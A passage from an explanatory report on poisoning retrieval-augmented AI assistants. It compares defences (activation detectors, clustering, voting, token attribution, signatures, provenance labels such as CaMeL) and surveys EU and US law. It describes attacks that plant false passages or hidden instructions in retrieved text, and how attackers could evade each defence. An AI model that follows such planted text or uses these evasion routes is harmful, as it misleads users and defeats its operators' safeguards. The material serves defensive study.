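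Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the finished reports. They compared the embeddings of each successfully poisoned report and the clean report on the same question, and found an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80, so a filter that looks for unusual reports would pass the poisoned ones. But the clean pairs answered different questions, which partly explains their lower similarity. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer comparison. In practice, a defender would not have a report known to be clean to compare against.

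### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a set of numbers called activations. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, used these to detect poisoned answers. They recorded the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model started to answer, both for correct answers and for cases in which planted text had produced the attacker's answer. They then trained a small neural network to separate the two groups. The detector gives each new answer the label of its closest match among about 100 labelled examples.

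On five open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 97 to 99.9 percent of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7 percent of the correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. The check took roughly two thousandths of a second per answer.

These results are much better than any text filter achieved against WARP, but the test was also easier. The poisoned answers came from three published attacks, and Tan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to get past it. Their examples also left out ordinary mistakes, such as an answer based on an outdated page. The questions were mostly about established facts, so the detector may partly pick up a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training. If so, it would do worse on subjects the model knows nothing about.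 The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 98 percent of poisoned answers but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. Out of a million answers, it will flag 98 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A company could use the alarms to decide which answers to check further, but blocking every flagged answer would annoy its users.

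### Clusters of similar passages

An attacker who plants several texts to support one false answer often has the same model write them all, so their embeddings tend to be close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in the first stage of its defence. The system sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and discards a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also checks how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding a group that contains clean text.

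In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, drops those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and decides which information to trust. The next table gives the success rate of PoisonedRAG, in percent, against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. A poisoning rate of 20 percent means one planted text per question.

| Defence | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
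|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Clustering only | 50 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| Clustering and the model's own knowledge | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clustering works well against several planted texts but poorly against one, because a single text has nothing to form a cluster with. CorruptRAG and the basic form of WARP each use a single text, so against them TrustRAG depends almost entirely on its second stage. These questions suited that stage because Llama could answer 70 percent of them correctly without any retrieved text. A model has no such knowledge of recent events, and it might even reject a true report that conflicts with what it learned in training.

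Zhou and colleagues also tried planted texts that varied in meaning, logic and style, which should make them harder to cluster. With a different model, Mistral Nemo 12B, the attack still succeeded at most 9 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the defence does not depend on near-identical wording. But the researchers designed this test themselves and did not optimise the texts to defeat their own system. A later defence, *SeCon-RAG* (2025), also begins by removing tight clusters, so it too assumes that planted texts cluster tightly.

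Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on defences and found that few report results against attackers who know how the defence works. They also see a growing mismatch between many defences, which look for text that is odd or easy to separate from the rest of the collection, and newer attacks, which use fluent text that fits in.

### Counting votes

A system can also limit the influence of every passage without deciding which ones are planted. RobustRAG (2024) has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore change only one of the answers being combined, however persuasive it is. If it claims that all the other sources are outdated, that claim can't affect the answers drawn from them.

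For a simple vote, this gives a guarantee. Suppose that A passages support the leading answer and B support the runner-up, and that an attacker replaces m passages. Each replacement can at most take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up. In the worst case, the leader has A − m votes and the runner-up has B + m, so the leader still wins if

A − m > B + m, which is the same as A − B > 2m

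The answer is safe as long as its lead is more than twice the number of replaced passages. If seven of ten passages support one answer, two support another, and one doesn't address the question, the lead is 5. Two replacements leave the first answer ahead by at least 5 to 4, but three can put it behind, 4 to 5. An attacker who wants an answer that no passage supports yet, such as an invented restaurant, needs four replacements.

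The same bound applies to votes that an attacker may already have changed. If the winner leads by more than 2m votes, undoing any m replacements would leave the same winner, so an attacker who made at most m replacements cannot have changed it. A system could therefore show its margin to the user or decline to answer when the margin is thin. Somebody still has to choose m, and the guarantee is only that m planted passages did not decide the answer, not that the answer is true.

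Answers in ordinary language are harder to count than votes, because two passages can give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG counts keywords or combines the model's probabilities for each next word, and both methods lose information. The RobustRAG paper measures certified accuracy, the share of questions whose answers are correct and provably stay correct as long as the planted text stays within a set limit. Xu and colleagues list certified accuracy of 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions about the news, but only 31 to 38 percent when the model had to write its own answer.

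Voting can't protect an answer once planted passages outnumber clean ones. In the TrustRAG researchers' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against RobustRAG 27 percent of the time with one planted text and 83 percent at the highest poisoning rate. RobustRAG also took about 12 times as long as an undefended system.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but replaces the vote with a test for contradictions. A small model compares every pair of answers and marks the contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model reads that set together and writes the final answer, which preserves the detail that keyword counting loses.

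The next table compares the methods on GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The Natural Questions figures are percentages of correct answers. A model graded each biography from 0 to 100.

| Task and method | No attack | Instruction in first passage | Instruction in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
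| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance on clean text and little under attack. RobustRAG's performance was about as stable, but it wrote poor biographies even without an attack. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false claims.

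They also prove that if the checker for contradictions never made a mistake, the method would keep exactly the clean passages whenever fewer than half were planted. With an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the checker's error rates stay below certain limits. The checker in these tests is about 91 percent accurate on ordinary pairs of sentences and 70 percent accurate on pairs designed to be difficult.

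Comparing the answers from every possible set of passages takes too long when there are many passages, so for 50 passages the system uses only 20 random samples of two. Each passage is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. A planted text in first place would appear in about four of the 20 samples, and one in 50th place would almost never appear. This protects well against planted text far down the list. But WARP's attacker edits pages that already rank highly, and for consumer products many of those are forums and blogs. For questions about these products, a high rank is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the page.

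### When a majority misleads

All these methods need several independent passages that answer the question, but the CorruptRAG paper found that often only one or two of the top five do. If two passages support the right answer and the other three don't answer the question, the right answer leads by only two votes, and replacing one supporting passage with a planted one can produce a tie. If only one source exists, as with a company's single report on last quarter's sales, no other passage can outvote an attacker's edit to it.

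Copies cause the opposite problem, because one edit can count as several votes. A planted sentence may appear in two overlapping chunks, and mirror sites, translations and articles that repeat a wiki's claim add more votes. In the 7 to 2 example, a single false sentence would reverse the result if it reached three of the passages supporting the leading answer. A system can merge passages from the same page before it counts them, but recognizing that two websites got a claim from the same source is much harder.

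Recommendations are a different problem for ReliabilityRAG. Shen and colleagues expect an attacker's answer to contradict the clean ones, which is reasonable when a question has one right answer, such as the best-selling car in the United States. But a city can have two good restaurants, so an answer that recommends Sol Azteca does not contradict one that recommends Suerte, and the planted passage could stay in the largest consistent set. A keyword vote would probably drop Sol Azteca because only one passage names it, but it would also drop a real restaurant that only one person had mentioned.

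Majority voting among sources also works poorly for recent news. On the day a company replaces its chief executive, most pages still name the old one, so a vote would reject the few that are right.

A vote's guarantee depends on keeping the passages separate, which a debate between models does not do. In Korn's debate system, the copies of the model read one another's answers from the second round on, so the copy with the planted passage could persuade the others. This may be why the CorruptRAG attack still succeeded nearly half the time, but Korn did not test a plain vote on the same passages.

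### Tracing an answer to its source

When someone notices a false answer, the operator of a knowledge base has to find the text responsible, or the next user may get the same answer. RAGForensics looks for that text by asking a language model which of the retrieved passages led to the answer. It can help only after someone has begun to doubt an answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to find the attacker's answer before the system replies. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each word in the retrieved passages affects the model's tendency to begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". Mathematically, a token's influence is the size of the gradient

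‖∇ₓ log P(y | passage)‖

where x is the token's embedding and y is that opening phrase. If a small change in x would change the probability of y a lot, the token has a large influence. TRACE collects words that are influential in several passages and then repeats the measurement with each candidate word in place of the opening phrase. If the same influential words still recur across passages, it raises an alarm.

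At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks and wrongly flagged 13 percent of clean questions, averaged over three small models. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer 81 percent of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. At a more sensitive setting, TRACE caught at least as many attacks as RAGForensics on every model and question set, but that comparison leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show which tool is more useful.

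TRACE responds to agreement between passages, whether the passages are right or wrong. In 17 cases chosen because at least three clean passages supported the right answer, it raised a false alarm 39 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues say TRACE is not proven against attacks that use a single planted text. They recommend it as a first screen that sends suspicious cases for further checks. Like RevPRAG, it needs access to the model's internals.

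An operator who controls the collection can easily delete the passage once they have found it. The researchers did not test whether deletion restores the right answer, and it may not do so at once. If the attacker planted ten texts and the system reads five, deleting those five lets the other five move up, so the operator has to run the question again after each deletion. The operator should also have a person check the passage before deleting it, because an attacker could report a true answer as false to get its source deleted.

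The developer of an assistant that searches the web has less control. It can exclude a page from its own results but can't delete someone else's forum comment, which other assistants will go on reading. Xu and colleagues found only four papers on defences that act mainly on the stored collection, compared with 42 on attacks that begin there. Two of the four cover tracing answers to passages, and the other two cover provenance, the record of where a text came from.

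### Ignoring instructions and believing claims

Strong models have become fairly good at ignoring crude instructions in retrieved text. In the 2026 tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed commercial models obeyed them less than 1 percent of the time, though a small, fast model did worse in Nakibly and Babo's tests.

Attacks tailored to one product have worked much better than generic instructions, as the demonstrations on Copilot Cowork and Copilot for Word showed. A low success rate for generic instructions therefore does not mean that a determined attacker will fail.

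A model's resistance to planted instructions is also a poor guide to whether it will reject false claims. It can refuse every instruction in a web page without knowing anything about the subject, but to reject false claims it has to work out which claims are true, and a fluent sentence about an unfamiliar product may give it no way to tell. Models therefore do much worse against false content. In tests by Bi and colleagues, even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, recommended fake brands in up to about half of the runs in which it encountered one.

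Models also rarely warn users that their sources disagree. Korn's more elaborate designs did so only slightly more often than the plain system. When a CorruptRAG text was present, the recursive system gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 12.7 percent of cases, the agentic system in 14.9 percent and the debate system in 21.6 percent. The true rates are probably about half that.

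## What do provenance records and digital signatures prove?

Filters and votes judge a passage by its wording, its meaning or its agreement with other passages, all of which a skilled attacker can imitate. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who changed it and when. It gives a defender evidence that doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes, such as the age of the account that made a change. A digital signature can reveal later changes to this record or to the text itself.

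### Hashing, signing and verifying

A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, which several of the systems below use, produces a 256-bit hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a hash that looks unrelated. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can, in practice, find two texts with the same hash.

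Embeddings change far less than hashes when a text is slightly edited. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed one group's standard deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 in a passage about American income tax. The embeddings of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so a filter that compares embeddings would treat them as the same text. Comparing their hashes would reveal the change, but not which version is right.

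Signing and verifying take three steps:

1. The signer computes the hash of the text.
2. The signer combines the hash with a private key, which nobody else should have, to produce the signature.
3. A reader computes the hash of the text they received and checks it against the signature, using the signer's public key.

The reader accepts text t with signature s if

Verify(public key, H(t), s) = true

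where H is the hash function. The check fails if anyone has altered the text since the signing or signed it with a different key. The reader also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to a particular person or organisation, which usually comes from a certificate that a trusted body has issued.

### One sentence from edit to answer

Stoner's false sentence about the card-game championship stayed on Wikipedia for about a year. Suppose a company copied the article into a knowledge base during that time and kept full records.

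| Step | What the record contains | What somebody can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The account, the time and the text of the new revision | Which account added the sentence, and when |
| Indexing | The page's address and revision number, the time of copying, a hash of each chunk and the company's signature | Whether the stored chunk still matches the text that the company copied |
| Retrieval | The question, the chunks that the system returned and their order | Whether the model received the sentence |
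| Answer | The answer and its citations | Which sources the model named |

Wikipedia keeps the first of these records for every edit, but whether the others exist depends on the company. Stoner's sentence about a championship that doesn't exist would have passed every check, because the account added it, the index held a faithful copy and the model received it.

### From a signed page to a single chunk

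If Wikipedia signed each revision of a page, a reader would need the whole page to compute its hash and check the signature. A retrieval system passes on only a chunk of the page, so the signature alone would not let the reader verify that chunk. Wikipedia could sign every chunk separately, but a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, would let readers verify individual chunks with only one signature for the whole page.

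Take a page with eight chunks, whose hashes are h₁ to h₈. The signer hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and likewise h₅₆₇₈

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The signer signs only the root. To check the third chunk, a reader needs that chunk, the signed root and the sibling hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The reader hashes the chunk to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the signed root, the chunk was on the page when the signer signed the root.

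The number of sibling hashes grows slowly, as log₂ n for n chunks. A collection of about a million chunks needs 20 of them, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Deciding what counts as a chunk is harder. Retrieval systems split pages at different points, so if a wiki built its hash tree from paragraphs, the systems' chunks would rarely match them. Removing a footnote marker during indexing would also change the hash. The company that runs the index could instead verify the signed page, split it and sign its own hash tree, but readers would then have to trust the company to have copied the page correctly.

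### Signatures already in use

Several systems record or sign the origin of text, software and media, but none traces a sentence all the way from a wiki to an assistant's answer.

| System | What it attests | How widely people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki revision history | The wiki received this text from this account at this time | Standard on Wikipedia and similar wikis, but editors don't sign their edits |
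| Signed commits in Git | The holder of a key approved this change to a repository | Optional in most projects, although Git hashes every change |
| Sigstore and package attestations | A particular publisher, or a particular project's build process, produced this software | Major package registries such as npm and PyPI support them, but publishers can leave them out |
| Content Credentials (C2PA) | The signer's account of a file's origin and edits | Mainly images, audio and video |
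| Transparency logs | Somebody published this entry, and nobody has quietly changed or removed it since | Chrome and Safari require them for website certificates, and Sigstore has one for signatures |

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes how Sigstore lets publishers sign software without guarding a key for years. Sigstore ties each signature to a short-lived certificate for the publisher's identity and records this in a public log. A related system, in-toto, attaches a signed statement to each step in turning source code into a finished product. In-toto is the closest model for a record that covers editing, indexing and retrieval.

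*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) explains that Content Credentials use a signed list of a file's origin and edits, which contains a hash of the file. The list has to travel with the file, and a screenshot or a conversion by a social media site breaks the link between them. Retrieval systems do something similar when they extract a page's text and split it into chunks, so a signed list attached to the page would not normally reach the model. The list's absence would prove little, because most legitimate text has none.

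A transparency log is a public list whose entries are linked by a hash tree, so its operator can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection. If a wiki logged the root hash of every revision, it would risk discovery if it showed one version to an AI company and another to everyone else. Logging a revision would not establish that its content is true.

### Proposals for retrieval systems

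Wanger compared seven products that store embeddings, including Pinecone, Qdrant and Chroma, and found that none had a built-in way to attest where an embedding came from. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Amazon's in less detail. The first three companies log which sources a system retrieved and cited, but Ansari notes that somebody who controls a log could alter it without leaving a trace. Ansari judged this kind of logging adequate against none of 12 combinations of an adversary's role and skill, and partly effective against four.

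Researchers have also neglected the problem. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, deal mainly with provenance. The survey covers work up to April 2026, just before *VectorSmuggle* appeared.

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate database for each subject. Experts compare each proposed text with its sources and vote anonymously on whether to add it. If at least 70 percent approve, the system adds the text and records its hash on a blockchain, a log that many computers maintain together. For each question, a group of computers retrieves documents, ranks them using language models and selects the best by consensus.

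The experts' vote protects readers from false text, while the blockchain only preserves the result. In tests, the cryptography for proposing and voting on a text took less than 0.6 seconds, not counting the time experts would need to check the text. Answering a question took about two minutes with 20 computers and five minutes with 100, but a real system could be faster because the researchers ran the computers' work one after another. They tested speed and ranking but planted no false text, so the tests don't show how well the experts would catch it.

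Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a cryptographic record of the evidence to each answer, so a reader can trace the answer back to stored passages. In Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the transcript of a talk about the system, the speaker acknowledges that the system detects only changes made after it has recorded a text. The speaker hoped it would stop 58 to 60 percent of attacks but gave no test results, so the figure is not evidence of how well it works.

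Wanger's proposal, VectorPin, signs the embeddings themselves. Each signature covers a hash of the source text, the name of the embedding model and a hash of the resulting numbers. A reader can therefore tell whether somebody has forged the signature, altered the embedding, swapped the text or used a different model.

Wanger designed VectorPin to catch employees who smuggle confidential data out of a company by hiding it in embeddings, not to stop poisoning. Statistical detectors missed one version of this smuggling, in which Wanger rotated the embeddings by small angles. In one test, the detectors scored at most 0.53 at all 35 settings, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Any such change would invalidate a VectorPin signature. The same check would catch an attacker who altered an embedding in the index to make a passage turn up for unrelated questions. It would not catch a wiki edit made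 before indexing, because VectorPin would sign the poisoned text like any other text.

If a company rents a search service, the provider could return passages other than the best matches. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an encrypted search whose results the customer can verify. A planted passage would still pass this check if it were the best match for the question.

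### Genuine signatures on false text

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. Patil states as a formal proposition that if a defence checks signatures but not content, poisoning by an insider with a valid key succeeds exactly as often as it would with no defence. The insider changes a number and signs the new version, and the defence accepts it.

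The saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot tests was an insider, so her false report would have had a valid signature. A signature could also mislead people about who wrote a text. When Copilot copied hidden instructions from a shared document into an employee's new report, the employee became the author on record.

On an open wiki, a signature could link edits to an account but usually not to a person. Zhemao, who invented Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia for ten years, could have signed every article with the keys of four accounts, which might have made the articles more convincing. Requiring editors to prove their identity would deter some hoaxers, but it would also drive away volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

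Attackers can also steal keys or get into the system that does the signing. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva list among their threats an attacker who compromises a signing key for less than $50,000. Patil points to SolarWinds, a software company. Intruders got into its systems and planted malicious code in its updates, which the company then signed and sent to its customers. An owner who discovers a theft can cancel the key, but everything signed between the theft and the discovery remains in doubt.

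Records of citations have a different weakness, because a passage can influence an answer without appearing among its sources. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measured this by removing one retrieved passage at a time and generating the answer again. Their influence score for a passage is

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

with both changes on a scale from 0 to 1. In their worked example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and its citations passed the audit. But one of the cited passages had little influence, while seven passages that the model did not cite each changed the output.

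This example is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It comes from a small model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers checked citations for 7,405 questions but did not run the removal test on all of them, because it would have taken about 11 times as much computation. A passage normally counts as influential if its score is above the median, so about half of the passages qualify by design. The score also rises when the model merely rewords its answer. Still, the example shows why an investigator should examine everything the model received, including passages it did not cite.

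### Ranking, delaying and removing text

Provenance can reduce poisoning if the system uses it to decide how to treat text. For example, the system can multiply a passage's similarity score by a weight based on the age of the edit and the editor's record. Suppose the system retrieves five passages, a new account's comment has a similarity score of 0.85, and the fifth-best established passage scores 0.72. Without weights, the comment takes one of the five places. If new accounts have a weight of 0.8 and established ones a weight of 1, the comment's score falls to 0.68 and it may drop out.

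Kumar and colleagues' study of Wikipedia hoaxes gives some support for this, since most legitimate new articles came from editors with a long record. But the weights would also count against honest newcomers, and a patient attacker could build up a record first.

The first version of RAGShield combined signed documents, a ranking that favours trusted sources, and a check for contradictions. *RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) reports that five kinds of attacker had no success against it, while an insider who edited documents in place succeeded 17.5 percent of the time. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed.

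*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that ranks sources by their record of leading to good answers and keeps their scores on a blockchain. This could lower the ranking of a source that is often wrong. But a score for a whole site would do little against an edit to Wikipedia, because the planted sentence would share its score with millions of accurate ones.

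A system could also require a second, independent source before it repeats a claim. Provenance records make this rule harder to cheat, because three passages from the same revision would count as one source. In Stoner's case, the records would have shown that the website supporting the Wikipedia paragraph had been registered recently.

The current version of RAGShield applies such a rule to dollar amounts and percentages in government documents. It extracts each figure, identifies what it refers to and compares it with figures for the same thing in other documents. In Patil's tests on material from the US tax authority, it caught all 430 altered figures, while defences that compare embeddings missed 79 to 90 percent of them.

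RAGShield needs another document that gives the same figure. If an insider alters the only document that does, RAGShield can label the figure unverified but can't show that it is false. A legitimate update also conflicts with every older document, so RAGShield uses the agencies' normal update schedules to tell legitimate updates from tampering. It got all eight test cases right, but eight cases are too few to show how often it would reject a legitimate update.

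Delaying new edits gives editors time to remove false ones before an assistant reads them. If planted text lasts L days on the page and the assistant waits D days before using any edit, the text stays retrievable for

max(0, L − D) days

provided that the assistant applies removals at once. With the earlier illustrative rate of 300 affected answers a day, a one-day delay has these effects:

| How long the text stays on the page | Affected answers without a delay | With a one-day delay |
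|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12.5 | 0 |
| One week | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| One year | 109,500 | 109,200 |

The delay stops most ordinary vandalism but hardly affects the rare long-lived hoax. It also makes the assistant a day late with every genuine correction and news event. A product recall might be too urgent to hold back, but an attacker could exploit an exception for urgent news.

When somebody discovers planted text, good records make it easier to remove the rest. Kapelinski and Kreutz store a signed record of each chunk's address, hash, indexing time and supplier. An operator who learns that a source is compromised can delete everything from it. In their tests with the PoisonedRAG attack, this deleted no harmless chunks, whereas deleting whole documents would have. The operator can also trace a suspicious chunk to its source by looking up its hash, without using a language model.

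The lookup fails if the investigator's copy differs from the stored text by even one character, or if two sources supplied identical text. For a wiki, the operator also has to decide whether to treat the whole site or each account as a source. Removing everything from Wikipedia because of one bad editor would discard too much, but removing only that editor's work requires a record of who wrote each sentence, since one chunk often mixes the work of several people. The platform has to keep that record, because a company that copies only the finished page can't reconstruct it.

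### Labels that block actions

Provenance can give its firmest guarantees when a system uses it to decide what an agent may do. The system labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted according to who could have written it. Anything that the agent derives from several pieces gets the lowest label among them. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the rule is

label(result) = min(label(a), label(b), …)

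Suppose an outsider's email tells a finance director's assistant to send the company's accounts to a new address. The accounts may be trusted, but the address came from the email, so the proposed message gets a label of 0. A separate program then blocks the message or asks the director. The program doesn't need to recognise the attack, so better wording would not help the attacker get past it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a program to carry out the request. The other extracts values, such as a date or a name, from untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before each action.

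CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated test set covering areas such as office work, banking and travel, with its guarantees in force. An undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

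FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers presented the same year, tracks confidentiality as well as trust. It can give the main model a reference to an untrusted passage instead of the passage itself, so one suspicious email doesn't make everything that follows untrusted. Both designs limit the assistant most in tasks where outside text has to determine the next step, such as "do what this email asks". The system then has to refuse, ask the user or relax its rules.

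The labels have to reflect who can write to a file, not just whether it is stored on the company's drive. A system that trusted every internal document would trust the saleswoman's report. The system also has to carry the untrusted label over from the files the assistant reads to any document it writes from them. Otherwise, the instructions that copied themselves between Word files would be labeled trusted after the first copy.

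Neither design would have kept Sol Azteca out of Co-STORM's report, because the user asked for restaurant recommendations and writing one down breaks no rule about actions. The system could still show the label beside the name, so a diner would know the recommendation came from a single forum comment.

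## What do platform operators owe the AI systems that read from them?

A platform operator, such as the Wikimedia Foundation, Reddit or GitHub, runs an editable shared source. Its downstream AI consumers are the AI companies that supply their assistants with content from that source. An operator often knows things that would help these companies, for instance that a moderator deleted a comment an hour ago, but it may have no duty to tell them.

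Suppose a forum comment recommends an unsafe supplement, an assistant repeats the advice and a user falls ill. The law determines whether the user can claim compensation from the forum or the AI company, and any contract between the two companies may determine whether one can recover its losses from the other. Even if neither has a legal obligation, people could reasonably say that the forum should have removed a comment it knew to be dangerous, or that the AI company should not have relied on a stranger's advice.

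### Five laws

Four EU laws and one American law bear on such cases. None of them gives an AI company a general right to accurate text.

| Law | Whom it binds | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host or search content, with extra duties for the largest | Mainly the public |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers and users of AI systems | Mainly the public, though one article helps some developers get information from their suppliers |
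| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products, including software | Individuals who suffer injury or damage, but not companies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | Anyone who uses the software, including AI companies, against security flaws |
| US Section 230 | Courts, by limiting the claims they can allow | Platforms, against most claims over what their users post |

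The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to dealing with poisoning. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to consumer protection and freedom of information. They must also consider deliberate manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" (quoted in Prighter's *Article 34*). The assessment can cover misleading content even if it is legal. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

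On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed both ChatGPT and Reddit in this top tier (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million and Reddit had 57.2 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Both have until January 2027 to comply. Wikipedia has been in the top tier since 2023, and *Policies and risk mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* describes it as the only non-profit, community-governed platform there.

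A planted Reddit comment that ends up in a ChatGPT answer will therefore be relevant to two companies' risk assessments. Reddit has to consider how people manipulate its forums. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. It is less clear whether the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching, an uncertainty that matters more for poisoned training data than for poisoned search results.

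Article 40 of the Act could also improve the evidence on poisoning, because it lets vetted researchers request data from these services to study systemic risks. Zhang and colleagues could count only the pages that OpenAI's product cited, but a vetted researcher could ask which pages it retrieved without citing.

The Act gives little help to an AI company that has been misled by content on a platform. Platforms have no general duty to monitor what users post, and a host normally becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about it and fails to act. An AI company can report illegal content, such as a fake customer review, through the same channel as anybody else. It might also claim compensation as a "recipient of the service", a term that includes companies looking for information. But it would have to show that the platform had broken a duty under the Act, and one false comment that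 moderators missed would not be enough.

The AI Act puts most of the burden on AI developers. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to protect those systems against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model fail. The article uses "data poisoning" only for attacks on training data, but a planted passage that a system retrieves would probably count as an input designed to make the model fail. These duties do not apply before December 2027, and most general-purpose assistants are not high-risk systems.

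Article 25 comes closest to creating a duty to AI companies. A business that supplies a tool, component or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the developer what information and technical help it will provide. A paid data feed might count as such a service. The article exempts most suppliers that offer their tools or services to the public under a free and open-source licence, so a volunteer wiki would probably be exempt.

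The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The user who fell ill could try to show that the assistant was defective and claim against its manufacturer. Someone who only lost money on bad advice could not claim under the directive.

A claim against the forum would be harder, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. However, the directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, and the preamble gives the example of traffic data for a navigation system. A lawyer could argue that a licensed forum feed serves the same function for an assistant. No court has ruled on this, because the rules have not taken effect yet.

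The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws in software, not with false text. From December 2027, it gives lighter duties to open-source stewards, organisations that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws and incidents, but the authorities can't fine it. A code host or package registry isn't responsible as a seller for open-source software that it merely hosts for others. These rules might help if an attacker got malicious code into a steward's project, but not if the attacker only posted a misleading comment there.

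In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so Reddit would probably defeat a lawsuit over the supplement comment, whether the sick user or an AI company brought it. But in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman sue over Yahoo's alleged promise to take down fake profiles of her, although it rejected her claim over the profiles themselves. An AI company could use the same reasoning against a forum that promised to report removed comments and didn't.

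It is less clear whether Section 230 protects an AI company's own answers, because its model writes them. A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for the content of its AI Overviews, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

Government guidance also focuses on the organisations that use the data. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published advice on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them, and recommends using reliable sources, provenance records and digital signatures. The advice is not binding, but a court could consult it when deciding whether an AI company had been careless.

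### What operators promise and supply

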